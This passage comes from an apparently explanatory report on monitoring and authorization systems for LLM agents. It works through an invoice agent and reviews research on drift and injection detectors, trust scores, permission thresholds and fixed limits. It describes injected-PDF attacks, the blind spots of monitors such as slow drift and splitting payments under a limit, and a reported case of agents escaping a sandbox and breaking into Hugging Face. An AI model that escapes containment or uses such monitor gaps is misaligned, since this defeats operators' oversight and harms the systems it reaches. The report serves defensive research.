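The invented injection detector flags 80% of injected steps and 2% of others. Each flag adds ln 40, or 3.7, to the score, and each step without a flag subtracts 1.6, so D is about 2.6. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 steps, the bound is also about 2.6 steps. A single flag cannot reach the threshold of 6.9. If the agent reads Norwell's PDF and pays on the next step, the alarm would need a second, independent flag at that step. The company would have to use a stronger signal, accept more false alarms, or hold the payment.

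*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared this bound with real detectors, which had to notice when a language model answering from supplied documents starts making unsupported claims. Itkin used 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth, where people have marked the hallucinated passages, and 33 measurements for each token. After the onset, each token supplies an estimated 3.5 units of evidence. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the bound is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

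| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay when caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Nonlinear classifier on each token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Linear classifier on each token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |

These delays exclude missed onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false alarm budget was also generous. It allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, and answers average about 120 tokens, so this is roughly one false alarm per clean answer.

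Most of the gap arises because the network compresses the 33 measurements into a single score that carries only 0.78 units of usable evidence per token. This alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the limits of a theory built for long streams. Neither rescaling the score nor adding new measurements helped. Better scoring of individual tokens accounted for about two thirds of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear classifier, and accumulating evidence across tokens accounted for about a quarter.

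The 1.3-token bound is optimistic because it treats neighboring tokens as independent evidence. It also comes from one collection of texts, and tokens are much smaller units than an agent's steps. The formula also applies to agents, but the company would have to measure D on its own runs.

### An alarm trained only on healthy runs

A company usually has many healthy runs and few labeled failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) describes a monitor built for this situation and tested on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three software frameworks and four models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the introduction, 770 of the runs used real tools, but according to a later section, all of them did.

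The monitor relies on telemetry, meaning measurements that software can record without access to the model's internals. The basic version records 43 numbers per step. Of these, 32 summarize the text, four describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and the rest describe the action, including the type of tool, how long the action took, the length of the output and any error.

A small recurrent network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's telemetry. Most of its connections are random and never change, so fitting it takes 1.7 seconds. During a run, the monitor compares each prediction with what happened and tracks the errors with a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Text, uncertainty and actions each have a separate CUSUM, and the alarm uses the highest, because averaging would hide a change confined to the four uncertainty numbers. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5% of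 held-out healthy runs would exceed it. Recording and scoring a step takes under a millisecond.

Dubey inserted faults into runs to get failures with a known onset. The detection rates below are ranges across nine datasets, not all of which contain every fault.

| Inserted failure | Runs detected |
| --- | --- |
| The agent repeats the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17% to 100% |
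| The agent's goal changes | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects changed behavior much better than bad information. It would probably miss the misinformed invoice run, in which the agent does what it does every day. It also misses slow drift. The goal changes in the table were all abrupt, and none of the inserted failures was a prompt injection.

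Dubey then added nine measurements of what tools return, such as whether a result is relevant to the query and whether its format is valid. Detection of corrupted content rose by 31 percentage points, to just under 60%, and detection of behavioral failures also improved slightly. On some frameworks the new measurements had no effect, because the corruption did not change the recorded text. Telemetry still cannot reveal a wrong but well-formed number, such as a thief's account number.

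### When the run ends soon after onset

Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a simpler one that measures how unusual each step is without using earlier steps. In 1,002 runs with inserted failures, the accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the point where the failure began, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. On two datasets of short runs, the simpler monitor ranked runs better, with AUCs of 0.848 against 0.777 on one and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other.

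Runs in AFTraj-2K, a dataset that another research group built, rarely continued long after onset. Dubey tested the monitor on 1,882 of these runs, 771 of which had failed. The AUC was 0.745, but at the threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures. If the actual false alarm rate was near 5%, random alarms at the same rate would have caught about as many failures.

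Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the onset, and neither monitor detected any of these. Only 53 failed runs (6.9%) continued for nine or more steps after the onset. The accumulating monitor caught 50.9% of those, and the simpler one caught 17.0%.

For a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, an agent would have to deviate by more than 1.8 at every step to trigger the alarm within three steps. Even then, the alarm comes too late if the harmful action was the first or second step. An alarm that waits for evidence to build up is therefore a poor way to prevent most failures of this kind, and the trust system needs a check that runs before the risky action.

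The 61% figure depends on how the dataset was made. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built AFTraj-2K from runs averaging 11.5 turns, in which teams of agents did math, coding and research tasks. They created more than half of the failures by inserting an error into a successful run. For the others, language models proposed which step had caused the failure, and further models had to confirm it. An agent that works for hundreds of steps might leave more time to raise the alarm, although an injected payment could still follow the onset immediately.

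### A judge trained to stop at the first decisive error

Zhang and colleagues used this data to train an alarm, also called AgentForesight. After each step, a language model with 7 billion parameters reads the prefix and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have made a failed run succeed.

The model first learned from pairs of prefixes that were identical except that one also contained the decisive error, so a single step changed the right answer from "continue" to "alarm". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right step and the responsible agent. Training with both stages worked better than training with either one alone.

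| Model judging each prefix | Safe runs flagged | Failed runs with the right step named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentForesight | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% |

The general-purpose models had nearly the same opportunity to find the error, but they interrupted far too many safe runs. Zhang and colleagues' training limited the false alarms that build up over many steps. AgentForesight took about one second per call on a data-center GPU, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took almost 26 seconds.

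AgentForesight's F1 for naming the exact step was 49% on research tasks, compared with 77% and 79% on math and coding. Research with tools is the closest of the three to invoice work. On Who&When, a benchmark from another group, the trained model again beat the others at finding the right step, but that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. The alarm may also go off later than the step it names, so a correct step number doesn't show that the alarm came in time.

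### Predicting failure from past outcomes

Labeling the exact step of each error is expensive, but many companies already record whether a task succeeded. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an alarm on such final outcomes, using about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks. To score a run without a language model, software turns each step into a record of the action and its result. A small recurrent network then reads the records in order and estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.

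Each threshold was set so that about 10% of successful runs would raise a false alarm. These results are from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Lead is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, counting failed runs with no alarm as zero.

| Failure predicted within | Failed runs flagged before the end | Successful runs flagged | Average lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
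| 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 17% |
| 8 steps | 98.8% | 11.4% | 26% |
| 15 steps | 85.8% | 10.9% | 38% |
| Any number of steps | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55% |

In a 15-step run, the average lead would be about two and a half steps with the shortest horizon and eight with the longest. Longer horizons give earlier warnings but miss more failures. Averaged over all horizons, the share of failed runs flagged ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% across the four benchmarks. A much simpler anomaly detector flagged every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run.

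Every task in the test data also appeared in training, so the alarm may partly have learned which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured its performance on new tasks or agents. A run can also succeed despite misconduct. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules and found that 21 broke at least one. An alarm trained on outcomes would learn to treat such runs, like the drifting invoice run, as healthy.

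*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit of PrefixGuard. It measures an alarm's lead time from the end of the run, because the data do not mark when the failure began. An alarm halfway through a run could therefore still come after the payment.

Ordinary measures such as AUC can hide whether a warning comes in time. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict when a language model would fall into endless repetition. In one model, the AUC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the repetition began as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that checked only whether the answer had reached its length limit also had a nearly perfect AUC, although it could never give advance warning. The selected probes usually warned before the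 repetition began in two models and after it began in the third.

Some operators want an early alarm mainly to save money on runs that are going to fail. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a learned monitor for a coding agent saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs it should have left alone. Waiting can be better when a bad result is easy to discard. In tests on research questions, Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish and retrying when its final confidence was low worked better than intervening midway. The furniture company could use this approach for a list of overdue invoices, but not for payments.

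### A change of model and natural failures

An alarm trained on healthy runs can fail when normal behavior changes. Dubey calibrated the telemetry monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kinds of tasks, tools and inserted failures. The AUC fell to 0.527, close to guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUC was 0.885. The poor result therefore came from differences between the two models' normal behavior, not from Llama being harder to monitor.

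The company would need to collect new healthy runs whenever it changed the model, the tools or the sampling settings. A provider might also update a model without the company noticing. A second alarm of the kind Xie describes could help detect such an update by tracking the daily share of flagged runs. If that share jumped from 5% to 40%, a changed model would be a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in bad agents.

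Failures that arose on their own were harder to detect than inserted ones. Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. Eleven runs failed. The agent stopped without an answer in seven, made up a count in three, and combined retrieved material without support in one. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts. Its scores were worse than chance at separating failed runs from healthy ones, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.42. Even after recalibration at the same temperature, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs.

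Eleven failures are too few for a reliable detection rate. Dubey planned a larger test and committed to its analysis in advance, but the 55 new runs contained only two hallucinations. That was below the minimum of ten, so Dubey makes no detection claim. The good results on inserted failures therefore have little support from natural ones. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven runs that stopped early, with no false alarms.

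### Judges, fixed checks and repair

A monitor that uses little compute could also decide when to call a judge that uses more. Dubey first simulated this with an assumed judge that detected 90% of failures and raised false alarms 2% of the time. The combination achieved 82% of the detection rate of a judge called at every step, with about 8% of the calls. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures and raised false alarms 5.2% of the time. When the simulation used these rates, the combination still needed few calls but achieved only 43% of the detection rate of a judge called at every step.

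The judge and the monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, while the monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases on the same dataset. Using both therefore makes sense, but if the monitor decides when to call the judge, the judge may not see cases that only it would catch.

Dubey got more reliable results from fixed checks in ordinary code. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. These checks and the monitor compared as follows on the same runs.

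| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculating totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating totals and checking required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a fair test had to use new runs. On 120 later runs, the two unchanged checks together caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. They also worked on Llama without adjustment, catching all 110 failures. The tasks suited the checks because each task had a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls. Invoice work has similar features, including a delivery record that the agent must open before paying.

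These two checks run when the agent gives its answer. A third checks the form of each tool result as it arrives. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted context, and nearly all of its alarms came within one step of when the corruption began.

Dubey also tested what to do after an alarm. Software returned each of 55 failed runs to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue from there with different instructions.

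| What the agent received | Runs repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing new, only another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

After Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons, only the last result was clearly better than another attempt. The success rate over all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct run was spoiled because the checks hadn't flagged any correct runs.

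Repairs after the telemetry monitor's alarms were less successful. In 25 runs with inserted failures, a retry fixed four of five cases of goal drift and no other kind of failure. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. The alarm therefore helped mainly by ending runs early, and looping runs stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. A rollback restores only the agent's conversation and cannot reverse a bank payment, so the company would have to run these checks while the payment is still on hold.

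## Setting permissions from the estimate

The trust system needs a rule that turns its probabilities into a decision about each action. Holding every payment for review would be safe, but the clerk would have to check each one and suppliers would wait for their money.

Let p be the probability that the agent is in a bad state (drifting, misinformed or injected), which the Bayesian filter supplies. If the system allows the action, the expected loss is p × L, where L is the loss that a hold would prevent. If it holds the action and the agent was healthy, the needless hold costs C, so the expected cost of holding is (1 − p) × C. Holding is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to

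p > C / (C + L)

Charles Elkan worked out such thresholds in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). *PRISM* (2026) derives a similar one for an assistant deciding whether to offer help or stay silent.

Suppose holding a payment needlessly costs the furniture company €20 in staff time and delay, and making a bad payment loses the company the full amount. The costs in this example are invented.

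| Action | Loss a hold prevents | Hold if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a record | €1 | 95% |
| Small payment | €200 | 9.1% |
| Norwell's invoice | €4,800 | 0.4% |
| Large payment, if the bank raised the agent's limit | €20,000 | 0.1% |

In the filter example, the three bad states had a combined probability of 3% before any signal and 19% after one injection flag. The system therefore allows the €200 payment before the flag and holds it afterward. It would hold the €20,000 payment and allow the read at either probability, so the estimate hardly affects those two decisions.

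Under the formula, the system holds payments above about €650 at 3% and above about €86 at 19%, so one flag changes the decision only for payments between these amounts. The system would hold Norwell's €4,800 invoice even on an ordinary day. If the company's records showed that bad states were ten times rarer, the upper limit would rise to about €6,600 and the invoice would normally pass.

### What the rule leaves out

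The formula assumes that a justified hold costs nothing, although it also takes the clerk's time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) assigns the same cost to every escalation, needed or not, which changes the threshold to C/L. The threshold for the €200 payment is then 10% instead of 9.1%. For the €1 read it is above 100%, so the system would never hold it.

The probability also has to be accurate. *Act or Escalate?* shows that a constant error in the probability shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that larger errors lead to greater losses. If the filter's estimates were 5 percentage points too low, the system would hold the €200 payment only when the true probability was above 14%. For a €20,000 payment, the filter would have to distinguish 0.05% from 0.2%, which requires far more precision than the company could get from reviewing a thousand runs.

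The cost of a hold also varies, because staff have limited time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching for an answer or put a question to a person. In its example, the agent asks at once if the fee for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60. If the furniture company's clerk already had a long queue and a needless hold cost €60, the threshold for holding a €200 payment would rise to 23%, and one injection flag would no longer be enough to justify a hold.

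A single value of L also hides differences between the states. Suppose a €200 payment costs the company €10 if the agent is drifting (the debt is real, but someone has to explain the payment), €50 if it is misinformed (Norwell refunds most duplicates) and €200 if it is injected. The system can multiply each probability by its own loss and add the results:

| | Mostly injected | Mostly drifting |
| --- | --- | --- |
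| Drifting | 1.3% | 16.7% |
| Misinformed | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Injected | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| Expected loss if allowed | €34 | €5 |
| Expected cost of a hold | €16 | €16 |
| Cheaper choice | Hold | Allow |

The combined probability is 19% in both columns, but the choice with the lower expected loss differs. *CATWAY* (2026) uses the same approach for robots that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. In its loss function, each of the three states that count against executing a command has its own weight, from 2 to 18.

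Finally, the formula applies to one action at a time. An attacker who discovers that payments under €86 pass even after a flag could request fifty of them, so L should include what the agent has already paid during the run. Errors can also spread when later actions rely on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how many actions people should review when errors spread this way. In its example, they should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, and almost all actions when it is 80% of the review cost, even though reviewing any one action still costs more than the harm it prevents.

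### Matching the response to the state

A trust system can do more than hold or allow an action. The most useful response depends on which state is most likely.

| Likely state | Response | Evidence from the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting | Restate the clerk's request and have the agent plan again. | If the agent drops the payment, it was probably drifting. |
| Misinformed | Reload the ledger or consult another reliable source. | If the new record differs, the agent was relying on a bad one. |
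| Injected | Remove the PDF's free text and any plan based on it, and withdraw the payment and email tools. | If the agent no longer proposes the payment, the text was probably behind it. |

Restating the task takes little effort, but it doesn't help a misinformed agent, which is already following the request. An agent that has drifted for a long time may also need a fresh history, because drift can persist in the text it reads.

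An agent can still do some work when its tools are restricted. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) leaves read-only tools available but hides tools that send, delete, share, pay or update until the required authorization is present. An invoice agent under suspicion could still open the delivery record, which might show whether the payment is justified.

Most responses remove only part of the risk. *CASEL* (2026) compares the expected harm that a response removes with its cost. After the injection flag, reloading the ledger addresses only the 0.8% chance that the agent is misinformed. On a €200 payment, the reload is worth at most €1.60, so it is worthwhile if it costs a few cents.

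Gathering more evidence before deciding can be better than an immediate hold. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) treats the decision as a choice between acting, abstaining and paying for more information first. Suppose the €200 payment has a 19% chance of being bad, and an automatic check of the delivery record costs €0.10. The check fails for 80% of bad payments and 2% of good ones. If the payment passes, the probability that it is bad falls to 4.5% and the system makes the payment. If it fails, the probability rises to 90% and the system holds it. The expected cost is about €8, compared with €16 for an immediate hold and €38 for making the payment without the check.

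Isolating the PDF can be just as informative. After the flag and the unfamiliar payee, the filter put the chance of injection at 79%. The trust system replaces the PDF with a short form containing only the amount, invoice number and account, and has the agent choose its next step again. Suppose an injected agent repeats the payment 10% of the time, an on-task agent 95%, and an agent in either of the other states 90%. The chance of injection rises to 98% if the agent doesn't repeat the payment and falls to 29% if it does. The form would still contain any false account number from the PDF, so the system still has to check the supplier file.

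Suspending the agent completely yields much less evidence, because the agent takes no further steps. A clerk's verdict on a held payment can supply some of the missing evidence, and it gives the company a labeled example. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that uses such verdicts to cap an agent's safety score. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, the score cannot exceed 70 out of 100. To test the agent without waiting for a real incident, the system also adds to its ordinary traffic a few artificial cases where the correct behavior is known.

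### TRAP and the slow decline

Some systems set a general level of authority instead of deciding on each action separately. In November 2026, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule of this kind, which they call TRAP. It combines three measurements between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

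Cutoffs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, TRAP immediately lowers authority to the level that the new score supports. It raises authority by one level only after the score has been at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three intervals in a row. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

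Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP on 100 synthetic traces, each with 100 intervals. The agent's condition worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. The researchers compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which requires three readings in a row to move in either direction, and with a fixed level. The table shows how many of the 20 intervals between the decline and the recovery the agent spent with more authority than its score supported.

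| How the decline happened | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP responded almost perfectly to a sudden decline but did about as badly as a fixed level when the same decline was gradual. It reacts to how fast the score falls, not how low it gets. Suppose the score starts at 0.55, which supports level 3, and falls by 0.06 in each of five intervals. The score ends at 0.25, which supports only level 1, but the agent keeps level 3 because no single drop exceeds 0.10. The symmetric rule compares the score with the bottom of the current level, so it eventually responds to any large decline. It is slow because it waits for three low readings before moving down each level.

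The excess lasted for fewer intervals in the longest decline, the opposite of what Shihab and colleagues had predicted. This happened only because the score took longer to fall below the level the agent already held.

TRAP also restored authority sooner after a sudden decline, first raising the level about 11 intervals into the recovery, compared with 17 for the symmetric rule. But 55.5% of its increases during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule. The level also depends on the agent's past, so two agents with trust at 0.68, stability at 0.76 and risk at 0.16 could hold different levels, one at 0 and the other at 3.

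Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they haven't tested it. They also didn't test any real agent. A simulator generated the measurements, the levels granted no actual permissions, and the weights and cutoffs were design choices. The result is still a useful warning about the invoice agent, which may drift slowly. The cost threshold avoids this gap because it depends on the current probability, not on how quickly it rose.

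### Evidence that no longer applies

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) starts from the evidence that justifies an agent's authority rather than from a score. Such evidence can remain valid but stop applying to the current situation. Suppose the furniture company tested its agent on 500 typed invoices and then began to receive photographs of handwritten ones. The test results would still be correct, but they would no longer support letting the agent pay invoices without review.

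In Shajari's system, an owner first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Software then determines which evidence is valid and applicable, which claims that evidence supports, and how much authority the owner's policy grants for those claims. The authority granted can never exceed the ceiling, and it may include spending limits, required approvals and permitted tools. If a market disruption created conditions that a trading agent's tests didn't cover, the system could lower the agent's position limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations.

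This approach also deals with actions that wait in a queue. Each time the agent's authority changes, the system increases a version number, called an epoch. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order under epoch 41. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. When the order leaves the queue, the final checkpoint rejects it because it carries the old epoch number. The invoice agent would need the same protection if an injection flag appeared after the system had approved a payment but before the bank received it.

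The checkpoint can reject an outdated action only if the system has noticed the change. The version check and the payment must also happen as one operation, or authority could change between them. Shajari ran tests only in a simulated trading system, where a local gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. Shajari did not test the stronger guarantee at the point where an action takes effect.

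### A trust score that other services can read

The bank can't see the agent's run, so it might want an estimate from someone who can. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a format for passing on such an estimate. AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is a proposed way for agents and services to communicate. The specification (version 03, October 30, 2026) is not a standard but an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

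The proposal adds a trust score between 0 and 1 to the document that identifies an agent. An issuer, such as the organization that registered the agent, signs the score together with the time it was computed. New agents should get a score between 0.40 and 0.60. The score is separate from the strength of the identity check, so an agent with a fully verified identity could have a score of 0.30 because of poor past behavior.

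Hood recommends that services reject old scores, with stricter limits for riskier actions. A score may be up to 24 hours old for a read-only query, five minutes old for an action that changes outside data, and 30 seconds old for a purchase. However, the draft lets issuers refresh purchasing agents' scores as rarely as every five minutes, in which case a score would be recent enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. Even a 30-second-old score could be from before the agent read Norwell's PDF.

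Hood compares the scores to credit ratings and lets each issuer choose the formula and each service decide which permissions to grant. A score of 0.78 mainly summarizes the agent's identity, history and compliance. It does not mean a 22% chance that the agent is in a bad state, so the bank couldn't put it into the cost threshold. The signature shows who issued the score and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is accurate. A bank that wanted to use such scores would have to compare them with the outcomes of past payments.

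### The SANS and AWS guidance

Guidance from September 2026 relies less on scores. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, wrote it with three AWS specialists for companies that are building or running agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they consider default-deny at the tool call the most critical pattern for securing agents. In this pattern, a policy engine outside the model checks every call and refuses any that the company hasn't explicitly allowed.

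High-impact actions go to a person regardless of the confidence score, while low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. This rule is consistent with the cost threshold, which is so low for a large payment that almost any estimate would exceed it.

When an agent crosses a set limit, software suspends it without waiting for a person. The software contains the agent on four layers at once: it revokes credentials and ends sessions; blocks outgoing traffic; disables tools and freezes the agent's state; and restricts data while increasing logging. AWS's *Agentic security* describes a tiered response, with immediate containment for some behavior and human judgment for the rest. For the invoice agent, full containment would suit a strong sign of injection but be excessive for a stale ledger.

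The guidance also recommends starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of normal behavior before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security points out that those agents keep running while the data is collected. During that time, the trust system has no reliable probabilities to compare with its cost threshold, so the company needs rules that work without them.

AWS's graduated autonomy design uses a score more directly. It rates an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and assigns it one of four tiers. Agents with 40 points or fewer can only read and list, while those above 90 have full access. To move up, an agent must stay above the next tier's threshold for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its tier's range, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the system detects an injection. Because the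 tier depends on how low the score is, a slow decline would eventually move the agent down a tier, unlike in TRAP.

If all 50 actions count equally, one bad payment can lower the overall score by at most 2 points. The separate triggers therefore have to catch sudden problems. AWS presents the design without test results, so it is unclear how often the triggers would catch them.

### Fixed limits and lost work

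A fixed limit applies whatever the trust system estimates. The company could limit the agent to €500 of unsupervised payments per day, or block payments to any account not in the supplier file. An attack that evades the detectors keeps the estimated risk low, so an adaptive system would leave the agent with full authority during the attack. A fixed €500 limit would cap the daily loss from unsupervised payments even if every detector failed.

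*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) makes a similar case. It notes that adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated detectors and cites an evaluation in which defenses built into the surrounding system were the most robust. Limits can still fail if the software derives them from text that changes. Long-running agents often replace older parts of a conversation with a summary, and in one case the software then approved a recipient it had refused before. The limits should therefore come from the clerk's original request, stored where the agent can't alter it.

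*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) measures both the protection and the drawbacks of such limits. The system checks every tool call against written rules and issues a short-lived permission for that call only. A rule can require another lookup first, or reject a payee whose details appear only in untrusted content. Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark for injection attacks.

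| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, before and after | Ordinary tasks lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 5.9 points |

The remaining attacks either needed only a text reply or used details that the rules did not protect. The losses are only 3 and 7 of 97 tasks on AgentDojo and about 6 and 3 of 51 on InjecAgent, and each result comes from a single run. A rival system that had the model write the rules for each task completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 78% for AgentCap. Its rules often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated, so the number of tasks lost to fixed limits depends partly on how well the limits are written.

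A rule that makes the invoice agent open the delivery record before paying should also check that the record shows a delivery, because an injected agent could open the record and ignore it.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they block useful work every day the agent is healthy. AWS argues that read-only access leaves most of an agent's value unused. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day and the limits block seven good ones, each costing €20 to process by hand. The limits then cost €140 a day, so they would have to prevent a €4,800 loss about every 34 days to pay for themselves. Limits on large payments and new accounts are therefore easier to justify than limits on every action.

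A company can combine the two approaches by setting a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority and letting the estimate only reduce authority below it. Shajari's system has such a ceiling, and AgentCap adds a trust score to its fixed rules. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal call. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to make changes after two such events and all permissions after three.

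A system that treats refusals as evidence against an agent can keep refusing a healthy one. In Suresh and Gao's example banking policy, a payment requires a score of at least 0.8. One mistaken refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal results to get back to 0.8. If it tries another payment before then, the system refuses again and lowers the score further. The company could avoid this by lowering the score only after the clerk confirms that a refusal was justified.

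Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings for the score. Repeated abnormal events always led to containment, which took between one and ten events, and the one legitimate request in each trial went through. These trials don't show how often healthy agents would lose their permissions in daily use, and the benchmark results don't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the fixed rules.

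## Testing the estimator

To measure how often a trust system would stop a healthy agent or miss a bad one, the furniture company needs test runs in which it already knows the agent's true state. It can make these runs in pairs. In one run, Norwell's PDF is an ordinary invoice. The other run is the same, except that the PDF also tells the agent to skip the delivery check. Because the two runs are identical until the agent opens the PDF, an alarm before that step is false in both. He et al. paired their drifting runs with healthy ones in a similar way.

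The onset label still has to come from the log, since an agent that reads the instruction and ignores it is healthy. Pinjari's AgentDrift benchmark distinguishes three ways of following an injected instruction, and a simple classifier based on surface features did very differently on them:

| What the agent does after the injection | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- |
| Serves the attacker in every later step | 88.0% |
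| Takes one harmful step among normal ones | 23.1% |
| Follows the attacker for one or two steps, then recovers | 8.2% |

The classifier caught 55.4% of attacks overall, but more than half of the attacks were of the kind easiest to catch. If the three kinds had been equally common, it would have caught about 40%. A single detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the mix of attacks.

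The healthy runs need variety too. AgentDrift includes 1,500 runs in which the agent resists an attack and 1,500 "hard negatives", in which legitimate content, such as an invoice the agent must pay, looks suspicious. Pinjari recommends reporting false alarms separately for each group. The simple classifier flagged resisted attacks at nearly twice the rate of ordinary runs. The small neural network in *DriftNet* (2026), which labels every step, flagged none of 218 resisted attacks and 2.9% of hard negatives.

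### Keeping the test separate

The company should keep whole tasks and tools out of the data it uses to train detectors and set thresholds. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognizing a familiar task. *DriftNet* shared no task template between training and test data and still had an F1 of 0.983.

Other clues can leak even when the tasks are new. Pinjari's pipeline was meant to draw on 50 invented users per domain, each with an employer and contacts. Several generation jobs running at once each created their own set, so the benchmark ended up with 1,141 users. In four of its five domains, most of these users appear in only one category of run. A detector could therefore learn to label a run "attacked" from a user's name alone. For the invoice agent, the company should therefore also hold out whole suppliers and invoice layouts.

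Constructed failures need to be checked against natural ones, which take a long time to collect. Of the 175 runs in which Dubey inserted no fault, only nine contained a hallucination. At that rate, finding 50 would take nearly 1,000 runs. Dubey also provoked agents into making up figures, but this left fewer than 15 healthy runs, too few to calibrate the telemetry monitor.

Developers can also test an estimator by replaying a real incident. OpenAI did this with the recorded activity of agents that had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the expanded monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is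 useful for measuring how long detection takes, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the test, and one case is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

### When reviewers disagree

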